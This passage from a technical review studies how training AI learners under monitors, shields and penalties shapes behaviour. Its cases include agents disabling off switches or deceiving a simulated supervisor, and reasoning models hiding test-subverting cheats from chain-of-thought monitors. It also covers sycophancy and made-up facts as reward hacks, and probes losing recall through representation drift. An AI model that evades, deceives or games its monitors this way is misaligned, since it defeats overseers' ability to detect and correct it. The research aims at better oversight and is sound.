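Methods differ in whether the learner treats the action it proposed or the action actually executed as its own. *RECREG* (2026), which trains a main policy alongside a backup policy that can take over, observes that some earlier work treated the proposed action as the executed one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the value estimator on the executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a setup that can also assign the reward to the unsafe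 proposal. The paper argues that, since the shield always substitutes a safe action, the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". Leaving this unlearned is acceptable only if the shield stays in place after training.

### How the theory fares in small experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions in an environment where a supervisor checks the learner by simulation. The learner chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and both have a flaw in the reward that it can exploit. In the real task, the learner earns 2 points for doing the task honestly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. The same actions earn 0 and 1 in the simulation. When the learner enters the real task, the supervisor first runs the learner's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the learner to abort the real task and lose 3 points.

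Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit it and lost 3 points almost every time. Early in training they had behaved as the supervisor intended, because of how the software broke ties, and had earned close to 2 points. They then learned a policy that earned much less. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited it. The evolution strategy exploited the real task but behaved honestly in the simulation, so the supervisor did not stop it. For each algorithm, all 100 runs reached the same policy.

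Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa are preferable here, even though they earn the least reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The evolution strategy earns the most reward by hiding the flaw.

A second pair of tests, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small environments for studying safety problems, shows the drawback of ignoring modifications. In one, the agent can take a detour to press a button that disables its off switch. In the other, it can pick up a small reward by drinking whisky, after which its actions often become random. In Langlois and Everitt's version, random moves replaced 90% of the agent's choices after it drank. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Both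 environments change the agent's actions, and an algorithm that ignores such changes also ignores the harmful ones.

For the same reason, a safely interruptible robot would keep going out in the rain. It also wouldn't prepare for an interruption it could predict. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people stop for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The robot should leave its work in good order first, but they suggest that getting it to do so may need a completely different solution.

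Langlois and Everitt conclude that the objective an algorithm satisfies in the long run predicts how it responds to interventions, and that the division between off-policy and on-policy learners does not. An *off-policy* learner can learn about one policy while following another, and an *on-policy* learner learns about the policy it follows. *AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes Q-learning's indifference to its being off-policy. But the repaired Sarsa, which is on-policy because its target comes from its own current policy, ends up with the same values as Q-learning. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, yet they behave differently from the repaired Sarsa and from each other.

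The guarantee holds only in the long run, which is a serious restriction. The convergence theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a separate table entry for each combination of situation and action, and unlimited visits to each entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may overfit to the situations into which interruptions push it. Every update to a network can affect the values of other situations, whereas extra visits to one table entry leave the others unchanged.

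In an informal experiment, Möhn trained Q-learning and a version of Sarsa to balance a pole on a moving cart, and ended the attempt whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. The cart's average position then shifted to the left, from −0.07 to −0.16 with Q-learning and from −0.06 to −0.12 with Sarsa. Möhn drew no firm conclusion from these numbers. They do not contradict the theorem, because it concerns interruptions that override actions and let the task continue.

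Turning off learning during an interruption does not solve this problem. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an interruption that effectively ends the attempt still limits the total reward. An agent that happens to lock a door or disable the operator gets a longer attempt and more reward, even if it doesn't know that a button exists.

### Where language models are likely to fall

None of these theorems covers the policy-gradient methods that developers use to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, in one artificial task. The learner chose among actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the software favoured the actions that the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged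 a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best and middle actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

Judging from the form of its update, GRPO should train a language model to adapt to interventions, though no experiment described here tests this directly. GRPO compares whole attempts by their rewards, without a table of values or a maximum over future actions. Suppose a monitor blocks the model's command and returns an error message, and the software trains the model on the text that the model itself wrote. The reward then reflects what happened with the monitor in place. Apart from GRPO's rescaling and the KL term, the update pushes towards higher reward under monitoring, as in Proposition 1. The model should therefore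 have an incentive both to avoid situations in which the monitor intervenes and to write commands that the monitor lets through.

In the corridor example, suppose the policy proposes "proceed" 80% of the time and the slower step 20% of the time. The average reward is 5.8. Proposals to proceed earn 5 on average, so they become less likely, and the slower step, which earns 9, becomes more likely.

The result is less predictable if the software records the monitor's replacement action and trains the model on it as though the model had chosen it. "Proceed" then appears in the record only when the monitor allows it, always with a reward of 10. The zero rewards count against "stop", which the model never chose. Suppose the policy is simple, with one adjustable score per action, and updates are measured against the average reward. A policy that initially chose "proceed" 80% of the time would then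 choose it more often, while one that started at 50% would move towards the slower step. The effect of training depends on the starting policy, so such a learner neither ignores the monitor nor consistently adapts to it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) takes a third approach, computing the gradient through the shield with the action probabilities the shield has adjusted. According to the paper, this gradient may still encourage unsafe but rewarding policies if the shield is uncertain about what is safe, so the method adds a separate loss for unsafe behaviour. This concern fits the inference above, since a policy gradient can reinforce whatever earns reward despite the shield.

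Monitors that read activations are a harder case, because their output depends on the model's weights as well as its text. The basic policy-gradient update changes the probabilities of the text and has no term that directly makes the activations look harmless. It can still have that effect by reinforcing ways of writing the same harmful command that happen to produce activations the monitor passes.

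The theory of safe interruptibility does not cover penalties. A penalty changes the reward $R$ but not the executed action, and every objective in the table depends on $R$. Even Q-learning would adapt to a supervisor who let it proceed and then deducted 5 points. Developers who penalise a language model therefore cannot make it indifferent to the monitor by choosing a different algorithm from this list.

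An incentive has no effect until the learner tries a behaviour that the incentive favours. In the simulation experiment, the evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training than the other algorithms to find the policy that deceived the supervisor. A language model starts training with many behaviours learned from human text, and these may well include ways around a monitor that a gridworld agent would take millions of steps to find.

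## Learners that come to rely on their monitor

While a blocking monitor is running, a learner that has stopped proposing a dangerous action can have the same safety record as one that proposes it constantly. The second learner relies on the monitor, so its safety record will last only while the monitor is running.

To define reliance exactly, take one trained learner with weights $\theta$ and compare its behaviour with and without the monitor. As before, $B(\theta)$ is how often the unwanted behaviour occurs when nobody intervenes. Let $B_{\text{on}}(\theta)$ be how often it takes effect while the monitor intervenes, and let $\tau$ be the highest rate the developers would accept. The learner relies on the monitor for this behaviour if

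$$B_{\text{on}}(\theta) \le \tau < B(\theta).$$

The observer effect is the difference between what a learner becomes when trained with a monitor and what it would have become without one. Reliance is a change in the trained learner's behaviour when the monitor is removed. A monitor that blocks every dangerous action but teaches nothing may leave the learner just as dangerous as unmonitored training would have. The observer effect on that behaviour is then zero, even though the learner relies completely on the monitor to prevent it. If a few accidents would have made the learner cautious, training it with the monitor leaves it more dangerous than training it without one. A learner can also rely on a monitor for competence, if it can no longer do its task once the corrections stop.

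### What a blocked action fails to teach

When a monitor blocks unsafe actions, the learner never experiences the crashes that would have counted against proposing them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a related problem called *action aliasing*. If a filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, many different proposals lead to the same executed action and earn the same return. The reward then gives the learner no incentive to prefer the mildest of these proposals to the most reckless.

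The learner can even become more reckless. Suppose a car earns one point for each km/h of speed, and a limiter caps it at 50. Its policy sets a target speed, and the speed it chooses varies evenly within 5 km/h of that target. With a target of 50, half of its choices fall below the cap, and it averages 48.75. With a target of 55 or more, it always drives at exactly 50. Training therefore pushes the target up to 55, but doesn't lower it if it drifts to 80 or 120. The car never exceeds 50 while the limiter is on, but it will if somebody removes the limiter.

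A penalty for each correction would change this, because proposing 120 would then cost the car something.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, combined blocking with a penalty to see whether a learner could master a video game without a single catastrophe. They chose outcomes in Atari games as stand-ins for real catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person could see each of these coming and prevent it at the last moment without being good at the game.

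For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one, and the learner received a penalty instead of the usual reward. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the researcher's decisions, with a threshold that favoured false alarms over misses. The Blocker replaced the researcher for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed, and the design never switches it off.

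Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001.

Road Runner was harder because the learner could gain points by dying. A death at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. Because the learner had no other reason to stay alive on the first level, this one gap in the Blocker's protection let deaths rise almost to the unmonitored rate. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker missed these deaths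 because the position looked unlike the other positions where the learner died. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained version cut deaths by a factor of 20.

### Why a penalty alone did not last

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained other learners that kept receiving the penalty but had no blocking after the human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward a learner could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than unmonitored ones but never stopped causing them.

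To find out why, the researchers counted how often the blocked Pong learner still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game, which was about once in every 100 episodes (0.012 per episode). The learner chose its actions partly at random, so some attempts might have been accidental. But when the researchers made it always take its most probable action while training continued, attempts rose to 0.079 per episode. When they stopped the weight updates but kept the randomness, attempts fell to 0.003. With neither updates nor randomness, it made no attempts.

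Continued training was therefore the likely cause. Saunders and colleagues attribute the relapses to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Once the Pong learner stays away from the bottom of the screen, its rollouts no longer include the penalty for going there, but updates continue to change its weights. In the trained network, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the learner tried the action again, the penalty retrained it to stay away.

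The blocked learner also forgot, but each time it relapsed, the Blocker prevented a catastrophe and penalized it. The learner relied on the Blocker until training ended. Once its weights were frozen and its randomness was removed, the Blocker had nothing to block.

Storing old experience is one defence against forgetting. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training robots behind a safety filter, stores earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe steps and keeps training the filter on them. This protects the filter from forgetting but does not protect the learner, whose reward contains no safety term.

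### The labour of supervision

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time their method needs by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, this gives

$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

The middle number was small only because an untrained learner attempts catastrophes all the time. Once the Pong learner learned to avoid them, the number rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a learner that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and the researchers estimated that a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the relevant rooms. A person would need at least a year to watch that many.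 They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to richer environments.

A well-behaved learner thus gives its own monitor few catastrophes to learn from. Saunders and colleagues suggest using learners that seek out catastrophes early, possibly in simulation. Automation would reduce the labelling time of 0.8 seconds but would not make catastrophes more common. Developers may, however, be able to reuse a trained monitor with other learners. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other learners, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

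### Safety filters on a drone

Engineers who can describe a hazard in equations can build a *safety filter* without thousands of human labels. This is a program that checks each proposed action against a model of the machine's physics and changes it as little as safety requires. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied the effects of using such a filter during training as well as afterwards.

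The simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. Tracking the figure perfectly would have earned a return of 250 but broken the position limits, which were 5% smaller than the figure.

The drone's learner used an on-policy method, which requires the software to store the action the learner proposed with the reward that the filter's action earned. The learner could therefore adapt to the filter. With an off-policy method, the software can instead store the filter's action and treat the filter as an expert to imitate.

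The filter made learning much more efficient because the drone spent its time in useful, safe situations. When the researchers also started every attempt from a safe position, the learner reached 80% of its final return ten times faster than with standard training and passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions. Each training step took about five times as long to compute with all their modifications, but this matters less on a real drone, where flights are slow and crashes are expensive. The full method broke the limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for standard training.

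Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a learner trained this way may become dependent on the filter. To prevent this, they penalise corrections in proportion to the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. The table shows the average return for several penalty weights, with the filter either left on or removed after training.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
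|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A developer who tested these learners only with the filter on would choose a weight of 1, and would get a drone that can barely do the task without it. Raising the weight to 10 lowers the return with the filter on by about three points and, on average, removes the drone's dependence on the filter. At that weight, the results without the filter still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50, compared to 14 when the filter was on.

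Return measures only how well the drone followed the path. Without the filter, every learner broke the safety limits, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations. The penalty therefore restored the drone's path-following more fully than its safety.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *CBF-RL*. They trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both a safety filter and a reward for staying within the safety limits, because they thought filtering alone might never teach the policy those limits. The real robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with no filter running. This success does not guarantee that the policy is safe, however. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a safety filter's guarantee covers the filtered action, not the policy running without the filter.

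### Keeping the filter on

The simplest response to reliance is to leave the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not limit how well the learner can perform, although many researchers have assumed it does.

Their proof concerns a *perfect* filter. Take the largest set of situations from which a learner can avoid failure forever, and call an action safe if it is certain to keep the learner inside that set. A perfect filter $\phi$ always outputs a safe action, and it never changes a proposal that is already safe. Together, these properties mean that the learner can get the filter to execute any safe action, simply by proposing it, and can never get it to execute an unsafe one. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of executing action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acting as well as safety allows. Then

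$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} Q\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

On the left, the learner chooses among all actions and the filter corrects its choice, while on the right, it chooses only among the safe actions. The best achievable value is the same on both sides, so a learner that masters the filtered task will do as well as the best policy that never risks failure, provided the same filter stays in place.

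The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter, environment and reward function don't change over time. It also assumes that the learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary task of this kind. The theorem compares the result with the best safe policy, so an unsafe policy might still earn more reward.

The same equation shows why the theorem doesn't rule out reliance on the filter. If the filter turns a reckless proposal into the best safe action, the reckless proposal is also optimal. A learner could propose a crash at every step and still meet the theorem's standard, provided the filter always made the right correction.

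Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked whether the car could still stop safely afterwards. With this filter, the car violated no safety limits in five runs per task, and it performed at least as well as cars trained without a filter. With a second filter, which used a neural network's estimate of danger, the car committed some violations, but fewer than cars trained without a filter.

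Monitors for language models are more like the second filter, because nobody can write down the full set of safe programs or answers. If a monitor misses some dangerous actions, one of them may earn the highest reward, as happened in Road Runner. If it blocks some safe actions, the learner may be unable to reach the best safe policy. Retraining the monitor during the run also breaks the assumption that the filter stays the same.

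### A robot that works with its filter

An imperfect filter can still be useful. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to be the first to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to force these failures. They then trained the players with the filter active and no reward term for safety, and kept the same filter on in competition.

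The players could learn from the consequences of each override, and Wu and colleagues say they learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions. In simulation, the players avoided violations in 90% of their games and won 76.5%, while the strongest of the eight rival methods won 56%. Against a human opponent, the robot scored in seven of ten attempts when attacking and defended successfully in seven of ten.

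Four of those rivals were standard methods trained without a filter, and the other four were the same learners with the filter added after training. Adding it raised their rates of safe play by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version of the game with separate attackers and defenders, it cut one method's win rate from 68% to 46%. These learners often kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting their play. Adding a monitor after training can therefore also hurt performance, because the learner has not had the chance to adapt to it.

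Wu and colleagues do not report testing their players without the filter, so the extent of the players' reliance on it is unknown. That may not matter for a robot that will always run with its filter. The drone with a penalty weight of 1 performed best while its filter was on. Reliance is a problem only if someone will later remove, weaken or replace the monitor.

### A car with a human supervisor

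Driving is a harder test of that conclusion because the monitor may be a person. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes a simulated car that learns from a human who takes the wheel when it drives badly. The car receives no reward from the environment and instead learns to value the human's actions above the ones they replaced.

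Those values describe how well the car and the human drive *together*. A car that heads for the edge of the road gets a rescue and a demonstration of good driving, so that situation can receive a high value. Li and colleagues found that, unless training penalizes takeovers, the car can learn to leave the road on purpose to make the human step in. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later system of the same type, had the same problem. Without the part that discourages takeovers, the car completed only 2% of its test drives. A version that kept this part but lacked a different one completed 85%.

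To prevent this, Li and colleagues penalise the car at the start of each takeover. The penalty grows with the angle between the car's action and the human's, each treated as a vector of steering and acceleration. A fixed penalty worked less well because people react late. By the time the human grabs the wheel, the car may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed penalty would discourage the correction.

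A car that depends on takeovers is clearly defective if the developers plan to remove the human. Replacing the human may also cause trouble, since a new supervisor who waits a second longer will let the car get closer to the edge. Even if the same person stayed in the car permanently, the car's reliance would itself weaken the monitor, because, as Li and colleagues note, frequent takeovers exhaust a human supervisor and lead to late or incorrect interventions. The rule above implies that reliance is harmless when the monitor stays in place, which might be true for a software filter that runs at the same speed all day.

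## When a penalty removes misbehaviour and when it hides it

A penalty comes after an attempt at misbehaviour is over, so it cannot stop that attempt as a human who takes control could. If the monitor that triggers the penalty no longer flags attempts, the learner has either stopped misbehaving or now misbehaves in ways the monitor misses. An experiment at OpenAI produced both outcomes.

In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Bowen Baker and five colleagues describe training a reasoning model on programming tasks. The model received a partly written code repository and had to make all the tests pass, which it could do by fixing the code or by subverting the tests. GPT-4o monitored the model's chain of thought, and the researchers lowered the reward whenever GPT-4o flagged that reasoning. GPT-4o did not see the model's actions in this experiment, so the penalty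 applied to thoughts about cheating and not directly to the cheating itself.

The penalised model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often than a model trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. The number of flags therefore fell much further than the amount of misbehaviour. OpenAI notes that the model could hide its cheating this way only because the monitor was limited to the reasoning.

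GPT-4o was a better monitor when nobody used its reports to set the reward. During the training of a frontier model, GPT-4o read the model's reasoning and actions and caught two hacks that affected nearly all the training environments. Engineers fixed the bugs that allowed them, and the cheating rate fell sharply each time. Once the hacks no longer earned reward, training did not favour hiding them.

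### Penalising the cheat itself

Wong and colleagues tested whether a monitor is harder to escape when it reads the answer instead of the reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer without writing any reasoning first. Besides the coding task, in which the model can overwrite the tests, they built two others.

In the medical task, the model answers a patient's question and earns 1 point if its answer agrees with a physician's. The patient also suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. A wrong answer that agrees with the patient still earns half a point. The hack is *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. In the third task, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person and earns reward for the number of facts, the share that are true, and the quality of the writing. The researchers doubled the weight on the number of facts,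 and the model learned to make facts up.

They compared the monitored runs with the original model, with models trained after the loophole was removed, and with models trained with the loophole but no monitor. They counted a coding run as hacked if hacks eventually outnumbered correct solutions or the answers degenerated into junk.

The basic monitors were an activation probe and a judge. The probe was trained to detect deception using examples unrelated to programming contests. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, with a prompt that described reward hacking in general and explained how the grader worked but didn't mention the loophole. The learner lost 3 points for a flag from either monitor.

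Most of the monitored coding runs still ended in hacking. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, but far fewer than models trained without the loophole.

### What a hack is worth

A monitor can fail in this way because it makes too many mistakes or because the learner finds a pattern in them. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues used simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict on a random 10%, 30% or 50% of attempts. These mistakes had no pattern for the learner to find, so only the average rewards mattered.

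Under the 90% accurate monitor, as in the earlier calculation, a hack is worth $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$ points. The 1.25 points for an honest attempt come from the model's 35% success rate at the time when hacking typically broke out, the half point for compiling and the cost of false alarms:

$$0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

The same calculation works for other monitors. The table uses the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured for the judge and the probe before training, and assumes that the monitors' errors are random.

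| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Value of a hack | Value of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe caught only half of the hacks, so hacking would have earned more reward than honest work even if the learner had never adapted to the probe. With the judge, hacking and honest work earned about the same reward. Part of these monitors' failure can therefore be explained without evasion.

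The payoffs behind these averages also vary widely between problems. If the model solves a given problem with probability $p$, an honest attempt under the 90% accurate monitor is worth $3p + 0.2$ points, which is less than the 0.8 for a hack whenever $p$ is below 20%. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the updates can reinforce hacking on the hardest problems even when honest attempts score higher on average. The model's average success rate on the training problems started at only 20%.

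*Steering RL Training* attributes one failed run with a 90% accurate monitor to the rewards for hacking. Even with the penalties, a hack earned more on average than the 0.5 points for a wrong answer that wasn't falsely flagged. The researchers calculated that raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have cut the value of a hack to −0.1. The higher penalty would also have taken more points from every honest attempt that the monitor flagged by mistake.

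Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how well a comparison of this kind predicts what a model learns. In one of their tasks, the model says whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns $r$ points if a checker confirms the failure. Nothing checks the answer "correct", which always earns $b$ points. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability $p$, honesty pays better when

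$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on this task, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics, where "I don't know" always earned a reward. In runs that started above the threshold, the model never ended up bluffing almost all the time.

Just below the threshold, the result depended on whether the model could improve in time. In one set of four logic-puzzle runs with $pr/b$ at 0.95, honesty fell at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85% because training raised the model's success rate. In a control group, the researchers rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so better answers earned nothing extra. The model ended up bluffing in all four of those runs.

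A very large reward for the honest answer also did harm. When $pr/b$ was 3, the two models trained on code learned to report bugs that were not there, and they labelled only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct.

These experiments had no monitor, but a penalty on flagged bluffs would act on the same inequality by lowering the average value of $b$. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not, so the exact threshold may differ for other developers.

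### Errors that a learner can find

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the simulated 70% accurate monitor did at least as well as the judge, which was 86% accurate before training, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems. By the calculation in the table, the simulated monitor should have deterred hacking less. Wong and colleagues conclude that whether a monitor's errors follow a pattern may matter more than how many it makes. A judge that misses a third of hacks misses particular kinds, and training reinforces those kinds. As the model produces more of them, the judge's recall can fall well below its level before training.

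A comparison of judges is consistent with this. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B classified a set of stored answers about equally well (85.2% and 85.7% correct), but the learner solved 19.4% of test problems after training against GLM 5.1 and only 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training and allowed less hacking. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. Wong and colleagues tried only four judges and call for more testing.

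A held-out judge may not catch such losses. In three of the runs monitored by Qwen3 235B, that model's accuracy as a judge fell by 43 percentage points. Accuracy on the same runs also fell for three judges that weren't used in training, by 34 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33 for Kimi K2.5 and 30 for GLM 5.1. These estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for GLM 5.1 runs from 12 to 48 points. All the judges also used the same prompt, and Wong and colleagues think that weak judges or poor prompting may be partly to blame. Even so, a held-out judge that resembles the training judge is likely to share some of its blind spots.

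Probes can also fail because the learner's activations change during training. To measure this, Wong and colleagues ran the same text through the trained model and the original model and compared the probe's scores. The difference is called *representation drift*. A negative value means that the probe detects less sign of misbehaviour in the text when the trained model processes it than when the original does.

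In the runs with a probe penalty, the model first settled on hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. The probe's scores drifted downward later, when hacking was already common, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This drift was concentrated near the layer that the probe read. Probes at more distant layers showed no such fall, so they might have served as a check on the probe used in training.

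Wong and colleagues trained a better probe on answers from three unmonitored runs that had ended in hacking, then repeated those runs with the probe as a monitor. None of the repeats ended in hacking, and the average drift was zero. When they used the same probe in seven runs with the training data in a different order, it still suppressed hacking, but drift reached −0.32. Few developers could afford to run their training once without a monitor just to build a probe for the second attempt.

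### How hard the monitor pushes

Wong and colleagues next asked how strongly a monitor should act on the reward. They defined *monitor reward dominance* as the size of the penalty relative to the reward from the task itself, averaged over the first 20 updates:

$$\text{dominance} = \text{average of } \frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}.$$

Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is the reward for compiling and $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the reward for passing the tests. If attempts earned 1.1 points on average and the monitor deducted 0.3, dominance would be roughly 0.27. Hacks are very rare in the first 20 updates, so almost all of this penalty falls on honest attempts. In effect, dominance measures how much of the reward a developer is willing to let false alarms take away.

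The researchers raised and lowered dominance by changing the size of the penalty, the probe's threshold, and whether the penalty was fixed or proportional to the score. Higher dominance correlated with less hacking (correlation of −0.65). Penalties that were small or rarely applied did nothing to prevent it. In those runs, the model didn't need to evade the monitor because hacking still yielded enough reward despite the occasional penalty.

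Dominance also had a correlation of −0.24 with representation drift. Drift is negative when the learner evades the probe, so stronger penalties went with more evasion. This relationship is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in drift, while the correlation of −0.65 between dominance and hacking accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking. Both correlations come from probes, because the judges' dominance never rose above 0.15, too narrow a range for a useful comparison.

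At the highest setting, with a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers. Drift in the degenerate runs with probes averaged −0.62, a much larger shift than in ordinary hacked runs. Wong and colleagues count these runs as evasion because the useless answers escaped the penalty.

One run by Wong and colleagues shows that a penalty can prevent misbehaviour and still make the monitor worse at detecting it. They had set the probe's threshold very low, and at the start it flagged about 60% of attempts. These were all false alarms, because the model never started hacking. By the end of training, the probe flagged almost nothing. But when they tested it on stored examples of hacks, using the trained model's activations, its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%. The drop did not show in the model's answers. If the model had started hacking later, the probe would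 have missed about half of the cases.

In the runs with probes, dropping flagged attempts instead of penalising them prevented drift completely. It did not stop hacking, because the model could still learn hacks that the probe had missed from the start. In the runs with judges, dropping flagged attempts worked no better than penalising them.

### Easier problems and better designs

Honest work earns more reward if the learner is better at it. Wong and colleagues used a standard set of training problems with an average starting success rate of 20%, and assembled two easier sets with rates of 38% and 49%. Under the 90% accurate monitor, an honest attempt at a problem from the easiest set would initially be worth about 1.67 points, compared with 0.8 on the standard set. A hack would be worth 0.8 on either set.

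Hacking was less common on the easier sets, with or without a monitor. Runs on those sets that did end in hacking also lost less of their programming ability, solving about 4 percentage points more test problems than runs that ended in hacking on the hard set. The researchers extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 updates to check whether easier problems only delayed hacking, and the rate of hacking barely changed.

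They then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard examples with easier ones. They also switched to more capable judges and, for the probes, used screening instead of penalties.

In the medical task, the basic probe had made no difference. The improved probe cut sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge cut sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. At the threshold used, the probe caught 75% of sycophantic answers in a test set but also flagged 48% of the non-sycophantic ones. Discarding so many acceptable answers did surprisingly little harm in this task.

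On the biography task, the improved judge eliminated hacking, cutting the share of biographies that counted as hacks by 86.2 points. The improved probe cut it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in stored examples but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. Using easier examples and screening made the probe's results slightly worse.

The improved judge stopped the learner from inventing facts wholesale but did not make it as accurate as training without the loophole did. A separate model checked the claims in each biography against Wikipedia. It confirmed 11% of them after unmonitored training, 32% after training with the improved judge, and 49% after training without the loophole.

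In a conference abstract, Wong and colleagues wrote that their designs reduced hacking from 70–100% to zero. In a later version, they claim only that some of the interventions reduced hacking to its level before training, which fits the biography results better.

### Why an earlier study looked more hopeful

The same team's first results on the coding task, in *Steering RL Training*, were more favourable to probes. All three runs with a probe penalty ended with 0% hacking, although the probe classified only about 80% of attempts correctly during training. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of three runs ended in hacking, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Taken alone, these results would suggest that a real probe can work better than a more accurate monitor with random errors, which is the reverse of the later finding.

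The two studies trained their probes on different data, however. In the first, the researchers used examples of the kind of cheating they wanted to prevent, including answers from models that had already learned to hack. The basic probe in the later study was trained only on general examples of deception. When the later study used a probe trained on hacks from the task, it also suppressed hacking. Together, the studies indicate that a probe works much better if its makers already know what the misbehaviour looks like. Developers often lack that knowledge, especially about hacks that no model has found yet.

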